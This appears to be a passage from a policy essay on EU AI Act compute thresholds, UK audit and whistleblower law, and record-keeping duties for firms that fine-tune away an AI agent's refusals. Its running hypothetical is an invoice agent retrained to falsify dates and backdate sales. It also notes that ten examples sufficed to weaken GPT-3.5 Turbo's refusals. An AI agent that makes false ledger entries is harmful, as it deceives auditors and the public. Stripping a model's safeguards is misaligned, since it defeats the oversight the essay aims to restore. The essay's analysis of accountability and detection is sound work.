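The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, to document how they built the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

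Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that threshold. The guidelines, which the European Commission (2025) published with an annex on measuring computing, allow estimates based on a model's architecture. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. For the invoice firm's 900,000 tokens and a model with 70 billion weights, C is about 3.8 × 10¹⁷. N is the same for the original training and the retraining, so the test comes down to a comparison of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion of them. A firm would have to retrain it on 5 trillion to become a provider, over five million times as many as in the invoice job.

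Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a firm that does not know how much computing the original model took should use a threshold of one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The lower threshold is about 88,000 times the size of the invoice job. A server with eight H200 chips would take about four months to reach it, assuming that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their advertised speed.

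The amount of computing is a poor measure of how much training has changed a model's refusals. In 2023, ten examples were enough to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that few current modifications are likely to meet the computing threshold. The threshold makes sense for its main purpose, sparing thousands of firms the paperwork of a model developer, but it means that these duties will almost never reveal that a model's refusals have been removed.

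Extreme cases leave some room for argument. According to Freshfields, the test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure only creates a presumption. Somebody who removed a very capable model's refusals about biological weapons might increase systemic risk with very little computing. The Commission promises to consider individual cases, but its FAQ presents the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. An agent that falsifies dates at one firm would not plausibly qualify as an extreme case.

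A firm that keeps a model in-house can still fall under the Act. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including uses that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. Ansari reports that nobody has worked out in detail how such duties would apply to a model in daily use. He also points out that rules based on the amount of computing used in training do not regulate how a firm later runs the model.

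Other parts of the Act apply depending on what an AI system is used for. The rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and personal credit scoring, but not ordinary bookkeeping. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these rules to allow time for technical standards. They will not apply before December 2027.

### Disclosure and protection for staff

The Commission's FAQ lists no duty for a firm below the threshold to disclose that it has removed a refusal. The Act's transparency rules, on which the Commission adopted guidelines in July 2026, require firms to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or certain AI-made content, but not how the system was trained. Industry regulators or customer contracts may require more disclosure.

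Accounting law also applies to the manager, because false accounts are unlawful whether a clerk or an AI agent makes the entry. The UK's Companies Act 2006 entitles an auditor to see a company's books, in whatever form the company keeps them, and to get explanations from its staff. The Act does not mention AI models, and a firm might dispute whether weights count as books, but it would have more trouble refusing to answer an auditor's question. Knowingly giving an auditor misleading information of the kind the auditor may require is a crime, so a manager who knew that someone had changed what the agent refuses could commit an offence by denying it to an auditor.

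An engineer who knows about the retraining may have legal protection for reporting it. The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers workers who reasonably believe that a crime or a breach of a legal obligation has happened or is likely to happen, and that reporting it serves the public interest. If the manager told an engineer to make the agent backdate sales, the engineer would have a good case. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, but it doesn't cover staff at many private firms. The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

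Protection is less clear for an engineer who reports only that the agent refuses less than it used to. Removing a refusal may not break any law, so the engineer might have to connect it to wrongdoing that someone else is planning. The training file could make that connection obvious, or it could look like routine date corrections. Governments could remove this doubt by protecting staff who report in good faith that a firm has disabled a safeguard against a crime, even if no crime has taken place.

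### Records that would make a removal visible

The most useful change would be to require any firm that lets an AI agent post to its ledger to record which model made each entry. The firm could store a hash of the weights and of any adapter with each entry, and keep a log of who approved each retraining and why. It would keep the training files and old weights for as long as it keeps its accounts, so that an auditor could test the version that made a disputed entry. Computing a hash takes minutes, and storing a 140-gigabyte model costs a few dollars a month.

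A dishonest firm could falsify these records too, but it would have to do so consistently across the ledger, the backups and the server bills, and would probably need help from whoever runs the machines. The records also let honest staff report something specific, such as "The agent changed on 3 January and nobody logged a reason." That is easier to report, and easier for an auditor to check, than a suspicion that the software has become too compliant.

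Hosts that offer managed training could keep similar records. A host could check every job with an auditing agent like the one Egler and colleagues built and keep the evidence for several years, so that an investigator with a court order could obtain it even if the account were empty. Customers would have to accept that the host keeps some information about their data, although it could delete the training file and store only the two models' answers.

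Developers could also add inspection rights to their licences, such as letting an independent tester examine a firm's model after a credible report from its staff. Small developers could not afford to use such a right often, and firms could avoid it by choosing a model under the MIT licence. A duty in accounting law would apply to the firm whichever model it used. The duty could begin with large companies, which already pay for an annual audit. Their auditors could add a few questions about the agent to the ones they ask about the people who keep the books.
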